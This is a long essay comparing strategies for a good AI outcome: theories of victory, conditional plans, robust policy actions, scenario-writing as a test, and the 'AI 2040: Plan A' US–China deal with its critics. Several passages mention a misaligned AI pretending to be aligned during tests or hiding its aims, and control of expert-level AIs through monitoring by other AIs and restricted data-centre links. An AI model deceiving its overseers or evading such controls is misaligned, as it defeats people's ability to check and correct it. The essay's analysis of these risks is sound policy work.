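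The failure of coordination is discouraging for an AI moratorium, because nuclear weapons were in several ways the easier case. They have only a destructive use, only rich states can develop them, and their development is fairly visible from outside in peacetime. Advanced AI would have many peaceful uses, and people can copy or steal a finished model. However, a country that develops superintelligence might have to worry that it will escape control and destroy the country, which is not a concern with nuclear weapons. Governments could therefore have a selfish reason to hold back from AI, but only if they believe the danger is real.

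Defensive acceleration has no such precedent, since a nuclear weapon can't stop another one that is already on its way. We therefore have some historical warning about the other two theories but almost none about this one, which could make it look better than it is.

The nuclear case also shows that a route may be available only for a limited time. Russell's plan depended on the American nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949 when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. None of these comparisons includes how long each route will stay open as a criterion.

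### Nine strategic visions

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call their nine routes strategic visions. According to BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a page from an online course on AI governance, the nine differ in whether companies or governments control AI and in whether its development is centralised or distributed. Delaney and colleagues rate each vision red, yellow or green on feasibility and on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. They call these ratings subjective.

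Separate columns for the three risks are better than a single score for security. A government monopoly on advanced AI, for example, might make it less likely that a careless company loses control of a system, but would put enormous power in few hands. Someone who looked only at the risk of takeover might miss this concentration of power.

The feasibility column is harder to use. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes rough estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that help with this. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D, which is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. The estimate falls to about 7 percent under Plan A, in which a strong international agreement slows AI development and enforces safety.

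Suppose the world is otherwise certain to follow Plan D. Raising the chance of Plan A from zero to 12 percent would then reduce the total risk by 0.12 × 38, or about 4.6 percentage points. Better safety work that cut the risk under Plan D by a tenth, from 45 to 40.5 percent, would reduce it by almost as much. A vision can therefore be worth working on even if it will probably never happen. The value of that work depends on how much it can change the vision's chances, which a red rating for feasibility doesn't measure.

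Delaney and colleagues then ask which policy objectives each vision supports. Almost all of them support better cybersecurity at AI developers, because stealing a model can destroy a leading country's advantage, break an international agreement, or give terrorists a system that its developer would never have released. A possible exception is Barnett and Scher's sabotage scenario, because very strong security would make the threat of sabotage less credible.

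The visions differ on whether the United States should seek a larger lead over China. A larger lead is an obvious aim for anyone who wants the United States to reach advanced AI first and then control what others build, but in visions that depend on a balance of power, it could even do harm by alarming the Chinese government.

The paper traces many of these differences to "cruxes", factual uncertainties that affect which visions are achievable and desirable, such as the pace of AI progress and how much AI will change the balance of power between countries. Identifying these cruxes is probably the most useful part of the method, because two officials who disagree about whether to widen the lead over China may really disagree about a forecast, and they can look for evidence on that.

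The choice of routes still limits every conclusion, because a comparison can't reject a route that isn't in its table. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* includes a route in which people greatly enhance biological human brains, which is not among the three theories of victory. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists dominance, relinquishment, immunization, standardization and co-production. A commenter on Katzke and Bullock's article suggested another route, in which a few powerful actors get along or deter one another. The reply, which may be right, was that such a balance would last only a few years because the actors would still be racing for more capable AI.

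### Plans that depend on what turns out to be true

A single best route may not exist. Katzke and Bullock think a robust theory of victory will probably be a set of conditional plans, each specifying which end state to pursue in a given scenario and which strategy to use. Each scenario is a combination of values for the strategic parameters, such as the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

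*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* explains that people can reason through scenarios one at a time when there are only a few. But the 2022 comparison lists ten variables, and if each could take three values, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 scenarios. Many of these are unlikely because the variables are correlated. For example, if advanced AI is still decades away, its capabilities will probably rise more gradually.

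*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* simplifies the problem by focusing on two main parameters: how hard alignment is, and how long it will take until AI can fully replace a human remote worker. It compares three strategies. In cooperative development, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and those developers deploy defensive AI widely. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes effective control of its AI companies and races to a dominant position. The third strategy is a global moratorium.

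| Time until advanced AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperate | Cooperate, with much stronger oversight than ordinary technology regulation | Moratorium |
| Less than 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |

If the timeline is extremely short, the analysis leans towards a moratorium even when alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. Its example of an extremely short timeline was 2027, which is now next year.

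The table assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. The authors think a moratorium would be the hardest to get governments to adopt. Someone who expects a race to end in war should also be less willing to choose strategic advantage, whatever the values of the two parameters.

The strategies also differ in how easily countries can abandon them. Countries that cooperate can later tighten the rules into a moratorium, or start to race if cooperation fails. Countries that have begun to race will find it hard to regain each other's trust. Countries could move from a moratorium to cooperation, but if chips kept improving during the moratorium, lifting it might cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

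An invented example shows how much this flexibility can be worth. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that alignment is easy and a 40 percent chance that it is hard, and that the strategies have these chances of success:

| Strategy | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race throughout | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| Cooperate throughout | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Moratorium from the start | 40% | 50% | 44% |
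| Cooperate, then switch to a moratorium if alignment proves hard | 70% | 40% | 58% |

Racing is the best of the three fixed strategies. The conditional plan is better than racing, even though its moratorium starts late and so has a 40 percent chance of success instead of 50 percent.

But the conditional plan requires people to find out in time that alignment is hard. If they never did, they would cooperate throughout and succeed 50 percent of the time, which is worse than racing. On these numbers, the plan beats racing only if they notice in more than a quarter of the cases where alignment is hard. That may be difficult, because a misaligned AI could pretend to be aligned during tests, and people would then see the same reassuring results whether alignment was easy or hard.

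Some people think the right policy is less sensitive to these parameters. When a reader asked what policies would make sense if AGI arrived in 2035, a reply from the AI Futures Project was "the same ones basically", since the group wanted a plan that would work at different speeds. But its Plan A depends on China's agreement to joint regulation, which Astral Codex Ten calls the linchpin, so the plan could still fail at any speed if China refuses.

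### Actions that help on many routes

Katzke and Bullock advise people who don't clearly favour one theory of victory to support actions that help with several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. If few such actions exist, they suggest going "all in" on one theory or a small compatible group.

Governments and think tanks already use a version of this advice. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that Britain's Government Office for Science developed the scenarios to make policy more robust. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, written for European policymakers, recommends twenty measures that perform well in all five of the think tank's own scenarios. But CFG used those scenarios both to find the measures and to test them, which partly guarantees a good result. Trying the measures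 in scenarios that someone else wrote, starting with the British ones, would be a harder test.

Whether the advice works depends on how uncertain people are about which route the world will take. Suppose a general measure raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point on every route, and a specialised one raises it by 5 points on a single route and does nothing on the others. If there are nine equally likely routes, the specialised measure adds about 0.56 points on average, so the general one is better. If there are only four, the specialised measure adds 1.25 points and is better. The specialised measure is better whenever its route has more than a 20 percent chance.

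With four routes, the general measure is better after all if the specialised one also lowers the chance of success by half a point on each of the three routes it isn't designed for, because the specialised measure's value then falls to (5 − 1.5)/4, or about 0.88 points. The case for robust actions is therefore strongest when people have little idea which route the world will take and the specialised alternatives could do harm. A policy to widen the American lead over China is a fairly good example of such an alternative.

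Spreading effort across routes can waste it, because some routes need a lot of work before they help at all. An agreement to halt AI development is of little use if inspectors can't find the chips. If each of four routes needs 10 units of work and a funder can pay for 20, dividing the money equally gives each route 5 units and achieves nothing, while funding only two routes completes both. CFG's list of twenty measures carries this risk, though it marks six cross-cutting actions as especially urgent.

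The advice can also favour weak measures, because most strong policies have a drawback on some route. Pushing for caution, for instance, may slow down careful developers more than reckless ones. Anyone who requires a measure to look good on every route will tend to reject strong policies and keep measures that nobody objects to. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* reports that there are "only a few specific policies" its authors are entirely comfortable with. It describes two: a select committee on AGI, and a chip policy that combines a registry of AI chips with equipment to restrict data centres to running existing models.

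*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defends a strategy built almost entirely from measures of this kind. (This is Charlie Bullock, not Katzke's co-author Justin Bullock.) Winter and Bullock want the American government to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while it builds its ability to respond competently later. They argue that such measures would reduce risk with almost no harm to innovation, and that taxpayers would pay most of the expense.

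The best argument for this is that a weak measure can make a strong one possible. A chip registry does little to prevent a catastrophe by itself, but a government that wants to enforce a moratorium will need to know where the chips are. The registry's value therefore depends on whether the government would use it while a moratorium was still possible. A government that builds the registry but has never considered what would make it halt AI development may well decide too late.

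Individual organisations can specialise while the field as a whole covers several routes. This works less well when the routes conflict. Money spent on helping one country win a race and money spent on a worldwide moratorium may partly cancel out, and the donors may not realise it. Katzke and Bullock therefore want organisations to state which theory of victory they are pursuing, in public where appropriate, so that others can see where their efforts clash.

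## Testing a model by writing it out as a scenario

Even within a single theory of victory, the conditions can conflict. These conflicts are hard to notice in a list, because a list doesn't show who has to act first, what they will know at the time or how their rivals will respond.

The AI Futures Project looks for such problems by writing scenarios. Its October 2025 essay, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, explains how someone with a proposal can try to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which the proposal makes the world better, and see where the scenario stops being plausible. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed success model so far.

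Writing the scenario exposed at least one serious gap in the group's plan. But a coherent scenario shows only that the plan is internally consistent, not that it is likely to happen or to work. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

### Six weaknesses that a story can expose

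The writer of a scenario keeps asking "what happens next?" and "is the world in equilibrium?" In equilibrium, every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its power and what the others are doing. If a company in the story could profit by breaking a rule but doesn't, the writer has to explain why or change the story.

One reader objected that governments often don't follow their interests, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. This makes it harder to forecast what a government will do. But a plan that fails when everyone acts in their own interest is fragile anyway, so it is still worth asking whether a plan would fail this way.

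The essay describes six kinds of weakness. The simplest is a proposal that contains only good intentions, which it calls "applause lights". Someone who proposes the democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to write the story, that they have no idea how it would work.

Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. One is to retrain workers after AGI, as governments have done after earlier waves of automation. In a scenario where AI does all knowledge work, the retrained workers move into manual jobs, then lose those too when AIs solve robotics.

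A proposal can also stop too early. Many strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the essay quotes the writer Gwern's response, "Then what?" The goal of winning the race doesn't specify what the United States should do with, say, a year's lead. It could hack Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or just enjoy rapid growth until China catches up.

Optimistic assumptions are easiest to miss when they concern other people's incentives. For example, someone drafting an international safety agreement may forget that countries that would otherwise race will look for ways out of it. A fifth kind of weakness is inconsistency between parts of a plan, and the essay's example comes from the group's own work on Plan A.

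Finally, a policy may not address the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but it can't tell whether the AI is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law making AI companies liable for damage wouldn't help the company choose between losing control of its AI and losing its lead. Supporters of liability might reply that it is meant for other dangers, such as misuse, or is only part of a larger package. The authors accept both replies. For small measures like this, they suggest adding the measure to the scenario one already expects and, if nothing changes, seeing how much one has to change the scenario before the measure matters.

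These are simplified examples that the authors chose to illustrate their method, so they don't show how often serious proposals fail the test.

### What a detailed story can hide

The paper acknowledges four drawbacks of scenarios. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles. It follows one path, so it can't easily convey that an event has only a 38 percent chance of happening. Readers may argue over details that don't matter. Writers may also become more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped.

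The authors think the biggest risk is becoming too attached to one scenario. Psychologists have found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, which is called the simulation heuristic. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written, because one more thing has to happen.

One remedy is to write several scenarios. *AI 2040* includes four alternatives to Plan A. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer spends some of its lead on safety. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S shuts down AI development. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in a comment on the project's launch post that he had written the alternatives in less detail and left their endings ambiguous. Readers will therefore find Plan A the easiest to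 imagine, so the simulation heuristic will still make it seem more likely than the others.

### The deal between the United States and China

Plan A responds to five problems with building superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that the most important is loss of control, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons.

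It follows four principles. The first is to gain time by banning runaway progress in which AI systems automate AI research. The second is to require total research transparency. Developers would have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations with those models would mostly stay private. The third is to let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no company or government has a monopoly. The fourth is to make the resulting growth in computing power reversible in case the deal collapses.

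In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the new administration proposes a deal to China. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. In hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing power, then pause all new training while they negotiate, and resume under the transparency rules. They move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. Each country still regulates its own companies, but can see what the others are allowing.

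Following the fourth principle, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. This is meant to prevent a much faster race if the deal collapses. Chips keep accumulating during the deal, so after some years a renewed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the scenario's authors, explains that neither country could defend data centres so close to its rival, so if the deal failed, each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. Both would then return to an agreed stock of chips that roughly preserved the balance of power from before the deal.

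### From the deal to 2040

The proposal slows the development of superintelligence but not everything else, so the summary in Axios' *First look* (2026), "slow everything down", is misleading. In the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities as fast as they think is safe. The economy grows so fast that countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. A "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person in 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs.

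In the mid-2030s, the governments pause AI development when AIs match or exceed top human experts. Astral Codex Ten explains that the case for safety then depends mainly on control, meaning that the AIs couldn't do much harm even if they wanted to. Their data centres' connections to the outside are so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor these AIs and report anything suspicious to humans, while other teams keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses.

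The delay is meant to give these AIs time to work on alignment. Researchers would first try to make the AIs honest and cooperative enough to do this work well, even if they couldn't guarantee good behavior in every situation. Vast numbers of the AIs would then look for ways to build AI that humans can understand or, ideally, prove to be safe. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion honest AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years.

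If they succeed, humans hand some powers of government to aligned AIs in about 2040. Elected leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI can refuse to launch nuclear weapons for someone attempting a coup. The AIs begin building superintelligence soon afterwards, though Astral Codex Ten says this timing is only for the story, and people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely.

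### A gap the authors found by writing

The AI Futures Project originally wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the scenario, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. It then added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. The group says this also changed which policies it considers most urgent now.

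Scher and colleagues identified the need for verification without writing a scenario, while designing MIRI's proposed halt. But a dated scenario also shows when the technology has to be ready, which a list of conditions can easily leave out. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology would take one or two years to prepare, so a president who wants a deal in 2029 has to start before then. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that the American government and industry build prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre, so there is still a lot to do.

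### The conditions that carry the plan

Much of the scenario could change without affecting the plan. For example, economic growth could be far slower. Kokotajlo has also said the plan would still work without its ban on releasing advanced models for anyone to download. But each condition in the table is necessary for Plan A to succeed as written.

| Condition | Why the plan needs it | What the authors think |
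|---|---|---|
| The American government decides to slow down | Little of importance happens before the deal | They assume it for the sake of the story |
| China agrees | The United States won't slow down alone | Plausible, because China is behind |
| Inspectors find nearly all AI chips | A secret project could otherwise overtake the legal ones | About a 10 percent chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 |
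| Dangerous AI still needs a lot of computing power | Inspectors can't find a few scattered computers | Breakthroughs that remove this need are rare |
| The deal lasts about ten years | Alignment research takes time | About a 50 percent chance that it fails or degrades badly |
| Expert-level AIs stay under control and do honest research | Humans probably can't solve alignment fast enough alone | Achievable with enough care |
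| People can tell whether alignment has been solved | A mistake would give power to misaligned AI | Open research and outside checks would help |

Some of these conditions can fail without causing a catastrophe. If the research visibly fails, the governments can extend the pause, and if the deal collapses, they can destroy the new chips. The worst failures are the ones nobody notices, such as a well-hidden project or an AI that only pretends to be aligned.

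*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year version of Plan A well. It estimates 50 percent for a crude slowdown that only limits computing power, and 20 percent for Plan D.

The 95 percent applies only if the deal lasts, so a government that attempts Plan A has a lower chance of success. If the deal fails half of the time and the world then has the same prospects as under Plan D, the chance of a great future is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 = 57.5 percent. That is still nearly three times the 20 percent chance under Plan D, so Plan A could be worth attempting even though the published story makes it look much safer than it is.

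A coherent scenario can't supply any of these probabilities. The AI Futures Project compares it to the blueprint a construction firm submits with a bid. A client can reasonably reject a firm that has no blueprint, but having one doesn't mean the firm should get the contract.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, at first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that this only reflected how hard the problem was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), adds that any realistic story contains some unlikely events. Both have a point, but the authors' estimate of 5 to 20 percent already covers anything similar to Plan A, so the story's detail doesn't fully explain why the figure is low.

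Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the scenario, complained that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are forecasts. For example, the countries in the deal make wise decisions about AI. If that is a forecast, it counts in favour of the deal, but if it is only a hope, wise decisions are a further condition for the deal to work. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, pointed to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones.

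### Algorithms that need fewer chips

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that controlling data centres isn't enough, because researchers who can share ideas freely may discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict AI research to people with security clearances and make it a crime to spread the results.

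One reply was that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms. Another was that if American and Chinese officials shared such an algorithm in secret, each government could run it without the other knowing, which would make the deal unstable. Kokotajlo also worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Openness has a drawback here too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that publishing all research would let secret projects use 38 percent of the progress made under the deal, compared with 7 percent if governments sealed the research off. But publishing would also give the outside world 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions, while sealing the research off would give it essentially none.

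In a discussion of Zvi's article, a defender of Plan A argued that sudden breakthroughs greatly reducing the computing power needed have been rare. The defender said people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and saw no reason why Plan A would put more effort into finding them.

The past record is less reassuring than it looks because, in Plan A, enormous numbers of expert-level AIs are looking for new kinds of AI that humans can understand better. Their search for a safer design could accidentally turn up a more efficient one, and under total transparency everyone would learn about it.

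### The case for a longer halt

Plan S would stop AI development for decades instead of allowing it to continue up to expert level. Soares prefers it because he expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks attempting it "doesn't look completely fatal" because it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S.

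Plan A expresses doubt that a halt would last. If any deal has an even chance of surviving each decade, a ten-year deal has a one in two chance of surviving to the end, and a thirty-year deal has a one in eight chance. A thirty-year halt would then be the better choice only if the extra time made people more than four times as likely to solve alignment. That is impossible if Plan A's ten years would give at least a 25 percent chance of success, but quite possible if the chance is as low as Soares thinks.

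This comparison assumes that both deals are equally fragile and that nothing good happens after one collapses. A halt might be less attractive to governments because it offers no economic boom, but it might also leave fewer chips for a renewed race. Plan A has the same difficulty if alignment is still unsolved in 2040. The plan allows the pause to continue, but the deal then has to last longer in a world with far more computing power.

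The value of a long halt also depends on what people do with the time. One commenter suggested using it to enhance human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo replied that enhancing most of the population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and might well take more than 60. But he called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

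### Why governments might refuse

The most damaging political objection is that no single set of terms may suit both the United States and China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up. Those are the concessions the US government would find hardest to accept. But China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to hold it back.

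*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, doubts that China would feel threatened enough to sign. The critique puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. Kokotajlo agreed that the argument for China's cooperation would be much weaker if China caught up, but said that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because both countries have to want the deal at the same time. They might if both feared losing control of AI, whoever was ahead.

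According to the same critique, the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree. If they hadn't, the only step left in the plan would have been to destroy each other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because radar can detect missiles, whereas the trigger here would be a judgement by experts who often disagree. Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited others to propose a better one.

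A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the American government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario. The government has legal powers to use, and a candidate in an election dominated by fear of AI could gain votes by promising a takeover. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies.

This is a good objection by the authors' own standard, since it identifies an actor who doesn't follow an obvious incentive. Nationalisation wouldn't necessarily prevent a deal, because a government that owned the companies could still agree to limit them. But spreading AI among many companies, which is one of the plan's four principles, would be much harder.

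Governments also have an incentive to keep the inspections and drop the privacy protections. If most of the economy depends on AI running in inspected data centres, governments could monitor almost everything people do. Kokotajlo accepted that governments might switch to a more authoritarian version of the plan, but he thought surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it.

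### Who judges the evidence

Soares's objection to Plan A is as much about people as about AI. He thinks the honest conclusion from alignment research will probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. He also thinks people are unlikely to accept that conclusion.

In Plan A, governments would face pressure by the late 2030s to declare alignment solved, because they would know that the deal might collapse and that a secret project might be catching up. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to.

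The main proposed safeguard is transparency, which would let researchers around the world check each company's evidence. This should help a lot if a company hides bad results. It helps less if everyone makes the same mistake, or if the AIs that do most of the research are misleading all their readers.

The AIs would also need good judgement about philosophical questions, such as which values to preserve. One of the authors called this "a big concern" in a comment on the AI Futures Project's scenario, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The team's most detailed account of the technical work is an alignment roadmap, but *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* notes that the roadmap is a "very rough draft" written for Plan C, in which developers have much less time.

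### If AI progress is slower or faster

Some critics reject the scenario's starting point. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Zvi expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050, because people would be accepting intrusive controls and delaying useful technology to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wished the scenario had included more about what to do if AI's ability to improve itself stalled.

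Buterin is unsure which world we are in. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them more willing to slow AI down. People who expect slow progress could accept this because they don't expect the triggers to occur. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, because people have ignored many earlier warning signs. The triggers might also come too late, since AI companies could automate their own research before they automate a quarter of other jobs.

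Faster progress would be a problem too. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no deal, so a president who takes office in 2029 still has time to prevent it. But Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028. If he is right, there is about an even chance that the most dangerous period will begin before that president takes office.

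Kokotajlo now regrets that so little happens in the story before the deal with China. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that this would also slow Chinese developers, because they rely heavily on American advances.

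## The objection that the conditions are too poorly understood

Critics of Plan A mostly dispute particular conditions, such as whether China would sign. A more general objection, which applies to every success model, is that people understand the conditions for a good outcome too poorly for any list of them to be useful.

The objection that the conditions are too poorly understood could mean that the model's terms are too unclear, that its list omits conditions nobody has thought of, that there are no past cases to learn from, or that a detailed model may make people more confident than they should be. Most of these complaints count only against relying heavily on a detailed model. The exception is unawareness, the complaint about conditions nobody has thought of. Its most radical version removes any reason to prefer one action to another, so it gives no reason to wait either.

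### Terms too unclear to serve as conditions

In the example of a donor choosing between alignment, coordination and a safe leader, alignment had a 60 percent chance. Nobody can judge that figure without knowing what counts as alignment. Suppose one expert takes alignment to mean that an AI follows instructions in all of its developers' tests, and gives this a 90 percent chance. Another takes it to mean that the AI wouldn't seize power even if it could, and gives this a 40 percent chance. If success needs alignment plus either coordination or a safe leader, the probability of success is 52 percent under the looser definition and 23 percent under the stricter one.

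Soares made a strong case in 2018 that this kind of confusion is fundamental. He was explaining why MIRI did "deconfusion" research, which aims to let people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 could not coherently explain why 8 plus infinity is still infinity, or what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. Later mathematicians, such as Georg Cantor, worked out clearer concepts that an ordinary student can now learn.

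Soares thought alignment was still at the earlier stage. A Go program won't take over the world however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a board. Some difficulties of alignment seem to begin when an AI reasons about the real world, but Soares couldn't say exactly what that means. Reasoning about the real world can't require an accurate picture of the universe, since hunter-gatherers who believed in forests full of spirits were still doing it. He concluded that people could not yet state the alignment problem precisely.

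Developers may not need clear concepts to build advanced AI, which makes the confusion more dangerous. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of the process. It selected for having descendants, but human brains pursue other things that used to go along with having descendants, and people now use birth control. Soares feared that developers would reach AGI in a similar way and then find that its aims differed from the ones they had trained it for.

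AI policy has its own version of the problem. Soares referred readers to Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Flynn argued in 2017 that the main questions, such as how to prevent an arms race, were so entangled and poorly defined that most policy work had to wait for "disentanglement research", which turns such questions into ones that other researchers can answer. He thought only three or four recommendations were safe to make to governments: fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid an arms race and, more tentatively, fund joint research projects between countries. He considered more specific proposals risky because it's hard to pass a law that does the opposite of one you have just lobbied for.

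A note at the top of Flynn's essay now reads "No longer endorsed". It gives no reason, so it's unclear whether Flynn rejects the diagnosis or only the career advice that went with it.

However, trying to state a condition is one of the main ways to find out that it is unclear. A reader noticed the ambiguity in "humans being safe" because the 2019 comparison of success stories had made it a column heading. Yudkowsky's attempt to define an adequate AI project showed that the alignment mindset was the hardest part to pin down. Disentanglement research isn't really an alternative to modelling. One of Flynn's colleagues suggested that it might produce a conceptual model of part of the subject, or a possible future broken down into separate hypotheses, and a decent success model would count as either.

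Writing down the conditions doesn't always clear up confusion about them. Soares expected that people could resolve some confusions only after resolving others, and MIRI's research programme had largely failed by 2020. Its supporters had also been vague about how resolving confusions would lead to aligned AI. People may also replace an unclear condition with a clear one that matters less, such as passing a particular test.

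Some of Soares's own examples suggest that useful work can come before clear concepts. Archimedes solved problems in calculus many centuries before anyone turned it into a system that others could learn, and Faraday made his discoveries without Maxwell's equations. But they could recover from their mistakes, and the developers of a superintelligence might not be able to.

The objection is therefore right about alignment. A model that gives alignment a probability without explaining what would count as alignment is of little use. But the objection is much weaker against other conditions, such as inspectors being able to find 98 percent of AI chips. That claim may be false, but its meaning is clear. Confusion about what counts as alignment matters most for plans in which somebody has to declare an AI aligned. Plan A needs such a declaration before people hand over any powers of government,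 whereas a halt doesn't need one until people want to end it.

### Conditions that nobody has thought of

A list of perfectly clear conditions can still be incomplete because of unawareness, which means not having thought of some possibilities at all, rather than being unsure how likely they are. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up superintelligence so that it could prevent other disasters.

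In the donor's example, success required alignment plus either coordination or a safe leader, and its probability was 34.8 percent. If success also requires a condition that nobody has listed, and that condition has a 90 percent chance of holding independently of the others, the real probability is 0.9 × 34.8, or 31.3 percent. This by itself wouldn't change the donor's priorities, because it reduces the benefit of each option in the same proportion.

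The priorities can change if an action affects the missing condition. Suppose the donor pays for diplomacy that raises the probability of coordination from 0.4 to 0.5. In the donor's model, this raises the probability of success from 34.8 to 39 percent. The real probability is 39 percent multiplied by the probability of the missing condition after the diplomacy.

| Probability of the missing condition after the diplomacy | Real probability of success | Change from 31.3% |
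|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 37.1% | +5.7 points |
| 0.90 (no effect) | 35.1% | +3.8 points |
| 0.80 | 31.2% | −0.1 points |
| 0.70 | 27.3% | −4.0 points |

The diplomacy does net harm if it lowers the probability of the missing condition below 0.313/0.39, or about 0.80. The donor wouldn't notice this harm because the model includes only the benefit.

The donor doesn't need to know how likely the missing condition was to begin with. Whether its probability started at 0.9 or 0.5, the diplomacy does harm if it reduces that probability by more than about 11 percent of its value. If there are ten missing conditions, all necessary and independent, the diplomacy does harm if it reduces the probability of each by just over 1 percent of its value. The threshold is also lower for smaller projects. One that raises the probability of coordination only from 0.4 to 0.41 does harm if it reduces the probability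 of a single missing condition by more than about 1.2 percent of its value. Most real projects are probably closer to this size.

A natural reply is that an action may be just as likely to help the missing conditions as to hurt them. If the diplomacy is equally likely to raise the probability of the missing condition to 0.98 or lower it to 0.82, the probability of success averages 35.1 percent, the same as if the diplomacy had no effect on that condition.

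In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves explains when this reply works. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That eventually changes which children are born, and one of them might become a murderous dictator. But it's just as plausible that not helping her would lead to the dictator. Greaves thinks people should give the two possibilities equal weight, so they cancel out in expectation.

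She is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness. This arises when there are some reasons to think that an action's unforeseen effects would be systematically better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. These arguments are too different to assume that they cancel out.

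A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, the problem also affects helping people across the road, so it is not a special reason to distrust plans for AI.

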